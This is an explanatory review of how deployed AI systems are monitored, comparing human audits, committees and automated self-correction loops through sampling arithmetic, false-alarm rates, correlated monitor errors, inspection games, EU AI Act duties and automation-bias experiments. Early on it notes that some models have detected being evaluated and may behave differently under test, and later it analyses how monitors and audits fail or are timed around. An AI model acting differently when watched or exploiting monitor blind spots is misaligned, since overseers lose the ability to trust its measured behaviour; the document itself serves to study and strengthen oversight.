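# Human review and automated self-correction in monitoring deployed AI systems

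## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it repeatedly after an organisation has put it into use. The system may be a language model that answers customers, a program that scores loan applications or a classifier that sorts patients in an emergency department. Someone has to check whether it still works as it did when it was bought, and fix it if it does not. Organisations have three main ways of doing this, which they can combine. They can audit the system by sending people to examine it at intervals. They can have a standing committee rule on doubtful cases and proposed changes. They can also build an automated feedback loop, which is software that measures the system and then changes it, or blocks an action, without a person deciding each case.

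In all of these activities, the party measuring the system often built it, runs it, or is paid by someone who does, so it is partly grading its own work. Anyone comparing human review with automated correction has to ask how far to trust such scores.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers commonly test an AI system before they release it. These tests are valuable, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* why they are not enough. The document, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. Many AI systems can also give different answers to the same request, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Some models have even detected that someone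 was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

The inputs to a deployed system also change. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says it is wrong to assume that automated systems will meet only the conditions their designers expected. It gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky. The training data had contained too few scenes of that kind.

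Monitoring also involves looking at who uses the system and for what. One participant in the NIST workshops remarked that the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or old people in care. The EDPS briefing describes a symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied to a general practice service in Britain's National Health Service. It says the health regulator raised concerns in 2018 that the software had missed serious conditions, including heart attacks. This account is second-hand and gives no error rate, so it illustrates how faults come to light in use but cannot show how common they were.

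### Monitoring, audit and correction

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. The term is more useful when it means repeated measurement, because a single measurement cannot show a decline. In an audit, people examine the system against stated criteria and report what they find. Correction is any action a person or program takes in response to a fault, such as reversing a decision, changing the model, restricting its use, or switching it off.

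Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the field differently, into control and oversight. "Control" covers operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers work that comes afterwards, or that belongs to policy and governance, and aims at detection, remedy or better incentives. They argue that oversight is worthless if it cannot detect failures, and that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs some means of control, because an alert cannot prevent harm if nobody can act on it. They acknowledge that the distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a factory line with a human quality inspector can count as a machine plus an overseer, or as one system that includes a person.

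### One triage model, three arrangements

Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads the age, symptoms and vital signs of each arriving patient and sorts them into "urgent" and "can wait". In the supplier's tests it sorts 98 patients in 100 correctly. In March a neighbouring emergency department closes, and many more old people start to arrive. Their heart attacks show up more often as confusion or tiredness than as chest pain, and the model saw few such patients in training. It now gets 95 in 100 right. Nobody has touched the model. Engineers call a shift of this kind in the incoming data "drift". (The figures here and below are invented.)

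In a yearly audit, reviewers arrive in January and draw a sample of last year's records. They ask clinicians to judge each case afresh and compare the results with a criterion such as "no more than two wrong in 100". By then the fault is ten months old, and nothing changes until someone acts on the findings. However, the hospital gets a careful review by people who know how each case ended and can ask questions that nobody planned, such as why so many of the missed patients were over 75.

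A committee of doctors, nurses and data staff could act sooner, if a case reaches it. If a nurse reports three missed heart attacks in April, the members can read the files, question the supplier, suspend the model for older patients, and later approve or refuse a retrained version. But they see only the cases people bring them, so they may attribute these three to bad luck. The committee's effectiveness also depends a good deal on its powers. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but EDPS staff note that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

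The automated feedback loop works in five steps:

1. Software logs every input, every output and, where it becomes available, what later happened to the patient.
2. It scores the logged cases, by comparing the model's sorting with the later diagnosis.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, for instance more than 3% wrong over the past fortnight.
4. If the score crosses the threshold, the software either alerts a person, which is called escalation, or makes a change itself, such as marking every patient over 75 as urgent.
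5. It measures again, to see whether the change helped.

If diagnoses arrive promptly, such a loop could catch the March fault in weeks. Scoring is the weak point, because labels giving the right answer are often late, costly or missing once a system is in use, as Rao and colleagues report from the literature. A hospital, for example, may never learn what happened to a patient it sent home. The loop then has to use substitutes, such as a change in the average age of arrivals or the scores from a model monitor, which is a language model that checks another model's outputs for faults. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and workshop participants said the field still lacks baselines and "deviation thresholds".

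A system's own decisions can also hide its mistakes. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing as a case in which feedback masked errors. The triage model has the same problem on a smaller scale, since patients it marks as able to wait may get fewer tests, and so fewer of its misses are logged. Automatic changes make monitoring harder still, because data from the two weeks after a change describe a different system from data from the two weeks before. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant asked how a tighter link between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift, but they record no answer.

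### Measuring the monitor

Auditors, committees and software all miss some faults and raise some false alarms, and a few standard measures make them comparable. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that contain a fault. If the triage model sorts 10,000 patients in a month and gets 500 wrong, the base rate is 5%. The *detection rate* is the share of faults that a reviewer or monitor flags. If it flags 400 of those 500, the detection rate is 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of faultless cases that it flags. If it flags 475 of the 9,500 patients whom the model sorted correctly, the false alarm rate is 5%.

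Many monitors give each case a suspicion score instead of a plain yes or no. Researchers often report the *AUC* ("area under the curve") for these monitors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrongly sorted patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly sorted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but not where the hospital should set the alarm threshold, which determines how many alarms the nurses get.

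*Coverage* is the share of the system's activity that a person or an automated process examines. It differs widely between human review and automated self-correction. An auditor might read 500 files from a year of 120,000 patients, while an automated loop can score every patient with a usable record. A process with high coverage but a poor detection rate can still find fewer problems than a skilled reviewer finds in a small sample.

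### Two meanings of self-correction

People use "self-correction" for two very different processes. In the first, a model revises its own answer before anyone acts on it. The triage model, if it were a language model, might draft "can wait", reread the symptoms and change its answer to "urgent". This doesn't change the model, so it has the same weaknesses when it assesses the next patient. In the second, a deployed system adjusts itself using its monitoring data. After a month of missed cases, for example, it might lower the threshold for "urgent" among older patients, which changes how it assesses those who arrive afterwards.

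Manheim and Homewood draw nearly the same distinction. Newer language models write out a chain of thought, which is working text before the answer, and can filter out unacceptable outputs there. Manheim and Homewood treat this as control inside a single system, not as automated oversight after deployment. In their account, feedback after deployment is either something the designers built in beforehand or a later modification prompted by an oversight decision. On that view, the loop's automatic change is also control, and control without a person watching requires someone to have defined in advance what the system may and may not do. The hospital's designers would have had to foresee a change in patients, or at least choose a measure that happens to respond to one. Evidence that models revise their answers well is therefore not evidence that such loops work, and the reverse is also true.

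### When the monitor scores its own side

A self-scoring monitor evaluates the party that built it, runs it or pays for it. Such monitors take several forms, which fail for different reasons.

A model may grade its own output, but it can miss errors even if it has no motive to hide them. If it has mistakenly learned that chest pain is what matters, for example, it may apply the same rule when it checks its work.

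A developer may evaluate its own system, as when the supplier's engineers measure the triage model's accuracy and send the hospital the result. Manheim and Homewood write that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them, and conclude that external review and audit standards may be necessary. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

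An outside firm that audits the triage model has no pride in it, but the firm may be grading the client that pays it. The supplier chose the firm and can choose another next year. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to its systems and staff. They face a related question about who controls that access.

Finally, managers may use a tool to rate the staff who run it. Suppose the hospital's dashboard counts how many alerts each shift leaves open, and managers judge the shift by that count. Nurses can lower the count by closing alerts without reading them. Workshop participants related this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

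A second, different model may catch problems that the first one overlooks, but adding one doesn't help if the supplier would prefer not to know about them.

### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST document is the broadest recent survey of the difficulties from the people who have to deal with them. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies at one, 26 from universities, industry and civil society at another, and 157 people at the largest. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and excerpts from the papers went into the same scheme of six monitoring categories:

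| Category | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality |
| Security | Whether it withstands attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and directives |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing |

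The triage model's falling accuracy belongs under functionality. Nurses' excessive trust in the model would come under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and the paper suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject.

The document lists as open questions how to "balance and integrate automated monitoring and human-validated monitoring", how often to monitor, and how monitoring relates to auditing. People may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a system at scale, and a human in the loop adds to the cost. But without reliable reference answers, an automated judge often has no firm standard to check against. These points are all testimony, which the organisers recorded only in notes, and they did not measure whether any method of monitoring finds more faults than another. The document does show that in 2025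 a large group of practitioners regarded the matter as unsettled.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles directly concern monitoring.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not generally require a person to check every output, so an automated loop is compatible with it as long as people can watch and intervene. For remote biometric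 identification, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the system's user acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must set up a monitoring system and a written plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider, which has the most at stake in the findings, is therefore the first to assess them. Public authorities supervise providers and can investigate them, but they will often start from data that the provider gathered. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. Under an amendment of July 2026 the template will be voluntary, which gives providers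 more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation but may make monitoring harder to compare between providers.

That amendment came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which also postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 14. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists medical devices among these products. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, so on a plain reading that article has applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. It can have little practical effect yet, because the requirements against which a provider must evaluate its system are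 also postponed.

Older systems are largely exempt from these duties. If a provider lawfully placed even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that installs a triage model early in 2027 could therefore run it outside these duties for years. The Regulation sets a final deadline, 2 August 2030, only for systems that the provider intends for public authorities.

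## What theory predicts: sampling, rare faults, shared errors and incentives

The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems, but it leaves open how much a given amount of monitoring will find. We can calculate part of the answer from a few assumptions about how faults arise and how reviewers miss them. The rest comes from game theory, because people act differently when they know someone is checking them. The figures below are invented for illustration unless they are attributed to a named work.

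### What a sample can catch

Suppose the hospital's triage model makes *k* serious mistakes in a year. Auditors read a random share *r* of the files, and when they read a file with a mistake in it they recognise the mistake with probability *s*. The chance that they both read and recognise any particular mistake is *rs*, so it escapes with probability 1 − *rs*. If the mistakes escape independently of one another, all of them escape with probability (1 − *rs*)^*k*, which gives:

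chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *rs*)^*k*

Suppose a hospital treats 120,000 patients in a year and makes 100 serious mistakes. If auditors read 240 files (*r* = 0.2%) with a detection rate of 0.8, they have about a 15% chance of catching even one mistake, so the hospital would get a clean report in most years. The auditors would have to read about 3,400 files to raise that chance to 90%.

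If reviewers know where mistakes are concentrated, they can improve their chance of finding one without reading more files. If 12,000 of the patients are over 75 and all the mistakes fall among them, a sample of 240 files drawn only from that group has about an 80% chance of including at least one mistake.

The formula also explains why automated loops are attractive. Software that scores every record but recognises only one mistake in 20 would still catch at least one of the 100 with a probability above 99%. This result relies heavily on each mistake being caught or missed independently of the others, and the mistakes of a single model tend to resemble one another. Suppose the software recognises 10% of mistakes of one kind and none of another, and the hospital is equally likely to face either kind. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the chance of catching anything falls to 50%.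 Checking more records does not help if the software cannot detect the fault, or if human auditors use a checklist that omits it. An audit can also find a mistake without finding its cause, so the formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the audit leads anyone to the underlying problem.

### How long a fault lasts

Now consider a fault that persists until someone finds it. Audits take place *T* months apart, and each finds the fault with probability *p*, whatever happened at earlier audits. If the fault begins at a random moment, the first audit comes *T*/2 later on average. It takes 1/*p* audits on average to find the fault, so after the first audit there are a further 1/*p* − 1 intervals to wait. The average delay is therefore:

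*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

Yearly audits that find the fault half the time leave it in place for 18 months on average. Even perfect yearly audits leave it in place for six months. If *p* is 15%, as in the first sampling example, the average exceeds six years. A loop that runs every fortnight, with a 20% chance of detecting the fault each time, takes about nine weeks on average to find it.

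Frequent weak checks can thus find faults sooner than rare good ones, provided each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. Often the checks aren't independent. The same software, running with the same threshold on much the same data, will probably return the same result each fortnight, so if it misses a fault once, there is no upper limit on how long the fault can go undetected.

One option is to combine the two. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a nuclear or chemical facility that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year and less intensively in between. The year-end inspection is certain to find any violation. The interim visits are meant to detect violations sooner, but they can miss them and raise false alarms. A hospital that runs a self-correction loop between yearly audits has a similar arrangement, although few audits of AI systems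 are likely to find everything.

### Rare faults and the cost of alarms

A loop that scores everything will also raise false alarms. Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that handles 10 million sessions a month, 100 of which involve serious misuse. Its monitor flags 90% of the sessions with misuse and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each month it will flag 90 sessions with misuse and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

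At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 840 hours a month checking alarms, or more than nine hours for every bad session they find. That is roughly five full-time jobs. If the 10 million sessions were one day's traffic, the company would need over 100 reviewers.

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine as *BD* / (*BD* + (1 − *B*)*F*), where *B* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it catches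 only 70% of attacks, the share falls to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are genuine even with perfect detection.

For rare faults, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected operators to ignore the detector long before the 2% level, because research in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

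The absence of an alarm is also misleading. In the chat example, 99.999% of all sessions are harmless, so the company could switch the monitor off and still truthfully report that 99.999% of unflagged sessions were fine. A developer that scores itself can therefore publish an accurate figure that gives no information about the detection rate. Estimating that rate requires testing the monitor on faults already known from another source, such as faults that testers planted.

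The illustration is too pessimistic in some respects because it treats all alarms alike. A company can rank alarms and read the most suspicious first. Many alarms may also come from one user, and a reviewer can clear these together. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond. Such policies help ration attention, but someone still has to choose which faults to leave unexamined.

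### Errors that checks have in common

The company might instead add a second monitor and send a session to a reviewer only when both flag it. Or, if it worries more about misses, it might send every session that either monitor flags. How well either plan works depends on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes.

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a fault is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). When each misses 10%, both miss 1% if the misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second monitor still helps, but it leaves more than five times as many faults undetected as the company would expect from multiplying the two rates.

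The formula works for false alarms as well. For the month of chat sessions, with two monitors that must agree:

| Arrangement | Bad sessions flagged | False alarms | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 840 |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 8 |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.5 | 86 | 5,000 | 420 |

With independent errors the second monitor almost abolishes the workload. With a correlation of 0.5 it only halves it.

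When monitors' errors are correlated, extra monitors soon add little. By a standard approximation, a panel of *k* members provides *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size provides fewer than two independent votes. Real models share errors on about this scale. Kohli (2026) estimates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine language-model judges provided about 2.2 independent votes.

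Committees of people face the same problem. The usual argument for them is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If members judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then a larger committee's majority is more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the committee grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a committee of three and 90% in a committee of nine. If members are right less than half the time, enlarging the committee makes the majority less likely to be right. When each member is right 40% of the time, the majority in a committee of nine is right only 27% of the time.

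A secret ballot does not make votes independent in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that members who never influence one another can still err together if they share a source of error, such as the same witness report or the same training. On the hospital's committee, everyone reads the same file. Suppose the file is accurate in five cases out of six, and each member judges those cases correctly 80% of the time. In the sixth case, the nurse recorded "tired" and omitted the patient's confusion, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall. But a committee of nine is now right 82% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if errors were independent. No committee, however large, can exceed 83%, because a larger committee is even more likely to be wrong in the sixth case.

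The encyclopedia calls the difficulty a tension between independence and competence. Votes can be made independent by considering cases with the same evidence separately, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and the members do worse than a coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, from premises they consider defensible, that large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. The committee above behaves this way. The hospital would gain more from a second source of evidence, such as a phone call to the patient, than from a tenth member.

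Correlated errors also make split votes less common, and many organisations treat a split vote as a reason to look more closely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, at least two advisers dissent from the rest in about 95% of cases. The share falls to 82.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and to 63% at 0.5. Unanimous errors also become more common as correlation rises, and a rule that escalates only split votes would miss them.

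### A loop that corrects towards a biased score

Committees and second monitors don't change the system unless somebody acts. A loop that changes the system automatically adds another risk, because it uses the same measurement to guide the correction and to evaluate the result.

Suppose the triage model should mark 20% of patients as urgent. The software estimates the right share from later diagnoses. Patients sent home with an undiagnosed heart attack never enter those records, so the estimate is 16%. The model currently marks 8%, and each week the loop closes half the gap between that share and the estimate.

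| Week | Share marked urgent | Gap the software measures | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8 points | 12 points |
| 1 | 12% | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Eventually | 16% | 0 | 4 |

If the right value is θ, the measurement has a bias *b*, and the loop closes a fraction *g* of the measured gap each round, then each round changes the setting *x* to *x* + *g*(θ + *b* − *x*). The measured gap is multiplied by 1 − *g* each round, so it shrinks to zero and *x* settles at θ + *b*. The remaining error is exactly the bias, which the loop can't detect. If the model had started at the correct 20%, the loop would have made it worse, and the measured gap would still have ended at zero.

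More data does not help, because it reduces random error but not the bias. The result assumes that the bias is constant and that the measurement responds promptly. If diagnoses arrive months late, the loop may overshoot repeatedly instead of settling. If fewer urgent labels lead to fewer tests, the estimate falls with the share and the loop settles below 16%. An occasional measurement from outside the loop does help. Auditors could phone a few hundred patients after discharge to estimate the missing four points, and the engineers could add them back.

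Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", covers this case and some worse ones. Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant.

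The mildest kind, called regressional, arises whenever a measure tracks a goal imperfectly. If engineers try 20 retrained versions and keep the one with the highest score, they select partly for luck. If half the variation in scores is noise, a version that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better. The engineers can allow for this in advance. They have much less warning of the extremal kind, in which optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relation between measure and goal breaks down. In the causal kind, someone manipulates a measure that was only correlated with the goal. For example, shifts with few alerts may also have few missed patients, but muting the alerts will not reduce the number of patients missed. In the adversarial kind, people deliberately game the measure.

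The damage from optimising a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies. If very large discrepancies are not especially rare, searching harder for high scores will increasingly find versions whose scores consist mostly of discrepancy. This is a problem for anyone running a self-correction loop, because ordinary operation produces few of the extreme cases that would show which form applies.

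### When the monitored party can anticipate the inspector

The triage model's supplier might time mistakes to avoid the auditors, although the model itself does not. Game theorists have studied this kind of evasion since the 1960s, at first for arms control.

Avenhaus illustrates the basic game with ticket inspectors on public transport. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and checking one passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the checks waste money, but if they check nobody, nobody pays. The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise. Inspectors check 5% of passengers, because at that rate the expected fine equals the €3 fare and passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging. Similarly, 2.5% of passengers dodge, because at that rate the fines just cover the cost of checking and inspectors are indifferent between checking and not checking.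 In general, the inspection rate is the gain from cheating divided by the fine, and the violation rate is the cost of inspection divided by the fine. Avenhaus notes that in Munich in 1997 the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, partly, he says, because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not truly random.

The same reasoning shows why random audits can deter more violations than an audit every January. Suppose the triage supplier saves €5,000 in any month in which it skips a safety test, and pays €100,000 if an inspector catches it. It will run the test whenever the chance of a visit that month exceeds 5%. If the audit is always in January, the supplier will test only in January. If the regulator instead decides at random each month, with a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance of a visit, it makes the same number of visits on average, but the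 supplier will test every month.

The lots have to be independent, because a supplier that knows there will be exactly one visit a year is safe once that visit is over. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls the alternative a "memoryless" plan, in which past inspections give no clue to the next. Sometimes an inspector can make only a fixed number of visits, a problem that von Stengel (2014) solves for repeated violations in *Recursive Inspection Games*. With one visit, 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, his formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in the first month. If the visit is still unused when two months remain, the chance rises to 1 in 3. He also shows that an inspector who commits to such a schedule in advance does better, because the other side then obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain. The inspector can publish the probabilities but has to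 keep the dates secret.

Behaviour outside AI fits the prediction. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* finds that US nursing homes slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches, and that patient survival falls and rises with their effort. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) reports that truck accidents rise sharply just after a roadside inspection, because drivers know that a second check is unlikely.

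Random timing takes longer to find accidental faults, though. A memoryless schedule with an average gap of *T* takes *T*/*p* on average, which is 24 months in the earlier example, against 18 for fixed dates. The best timing therefore depends on whether the main worry is accident or neglect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, reach a similar conclusion for firms that care about their reputation. Periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections at a constant rate are best when it mainly wants effort. If it wants both, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a set period after an inspection, then inspect some of the firms whose period has ended and move the rest into a pool for random checks. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that random inspections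 suit work that mostly prevents breakdowns, which describes much of the maintenance of a deployed AI system.

Deterrence also depends on how likely an inspection is to detect cheating. In Avenhaus's arms control model, a party complies if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the chance of escape times the gain. An audit with a 15% chance of detecting cheating therefore deters it only if the penalty is nearly six times the gain. False alarms weaken deterrence because a supplier that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

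An always-on loop leaves no gaps between checks, but people can still predict what a fixed rule will flag. If staff learn that the software ignores cases closed within an hour, they can close cases that quickly to avoid being flagged. These models also assume that the monitored party knows the odds of being caught and acts on them, so no inspection schedule will deter unintentional faults.

### When the audited party chooses the auditor

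The auditor can also compare its gain with the expected penalty. Suppose a firm earns €200,000 a year from auditing the triage supplier and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, so €1 million is at stake. If it fails the model, the chance of losing the contract rises by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of €400,000. If it passes the model despite a serious fault, there is a 5% chance that the fault is exposed and costs the firm €3 million in damages and lost business, an expected cost of €150,000. On these figures, the firm is better off passing the model unless the chance of exposure is above about 13%.

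This pressure can affect even an honest auditor. Few audits involve an outright lie, but many depend on whether the auditor counts a doubtful result as a failure. Misjudging a doubtful result is least likely to be exposed later, because nobody can prove that the auditor should have known. Embedded evaluators face the same pressure if the developer can end their access, and a developer that scores its own system faces it more strongly.

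Several changes could strengthen an auditor's incentive to report faults. If a regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund, the supplier can no longer punish an unfavorable report by switching auditors. Random re-examination by a second auditor makes a false report more likely to be exposed. A strong professional reputation also gives an auditor reason to report accurately, but only if faults eventually become visible, and rare or hidden ones may not. Economists have tested such changes to auditors' pay in the field.

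Letting suppliers choose their auditors can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing with any one auditor, because standards differ and samples vary. If the auditors' judgements are independent, a supplier that can discard a bad report and hire someone else has a 66% chance of a pass within three attempts. Independence works against the public here, because a supplier would gain nothing by switching between auditors who all made the same mistakes. Requiring suppliers to register each audit before it begins, and to publish the result, would expose the failed attempts.

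## Experiments with human reviewers

The sampling calculations above used a made-up figure of 80% for how often an auditor who reads a faulty file recognises the fault. Psychologists have measured actual rates since the 1990s, in experiments where they planted the faults themselves and so knew which cases were faulty. Most participants were checking a machine's output, and they often missed its mistakes.

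### Missed faults and bad advice

A reviewer who works with an automated aid can make two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. Psychologists call it an omission error when the reviewer overlooks a fault that the aid did not flag, and a commission error when the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation from the aid.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with an automated aid to people who did it without one. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they also watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could be wrong, but said the gauges and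 map never were. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

*Automation*, Skitka's fuller account for NASA, reports that students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although their instruments contradicted it.

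Over all 100 events, the group with the monitor got 88.7 right and the group without it 83.7. At the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, it raised the number of correct responses from about 72 to 83. At the other 12, it lowered the number by about six. If a mistake made when the monitor fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been safer without it.

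Students with the monitor relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it took over their responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals make the same mistakes, at least in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The magazine doesn't give the number of pilots or describe comparison flights without the message, so the trials support the students' result but don't show how large the effect is.

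### Rare targets

The monitor in the flight task failed on 12 of every 100 events. Faults in a deployed system may be much rarer, and people get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

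One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. They also seem to adjust to the frequency of each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if the triage model sorts 5% of patients wrongly, a heart attack that shows up only as confusion might occur once in several thousand files, and a reviewer used to more common errors could easily miss it.

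*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers, despite their training, also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, researchers put the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20% to 30%. Extrapolating from their own tests, they suggest that rarity might account for about half of those misses.

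This matters for automated loops that pass flagged cases to a person. In the earlier chat example, fewer than one alarm in 100 was genuine, which is about the prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30%. If the reviewers also missed 30%, the company would catch 63 of the 100 bad sessions, although its monitor had flagged 90. A monitor with fewer false alarms would therefore reduce the reviewers' workload and make them more alert to the remaining cases. However, reading a transcript is different from scanning an X-ray image, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

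### Checking a language model's answers

The students in the flight task could see from a gauge that the monitor was wrong, but people who review a language model's answers often could not have produced those answers themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this situation with two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an artificial language. The model was right on 75% of the questions, but the researchers told participants only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

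In the first study, 192 online workers answered four questions each, one of which the model got wrong when asked directly. The workers first gave their own answer, then questioned the model freely, and then answered again. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Questioning the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. The difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant.

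The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the detection and false alarm rates. Workers reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a detection rate of 38%. This rate is generous because in 20 of those conversations the model argued for the right answer. The workers' overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 18%, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

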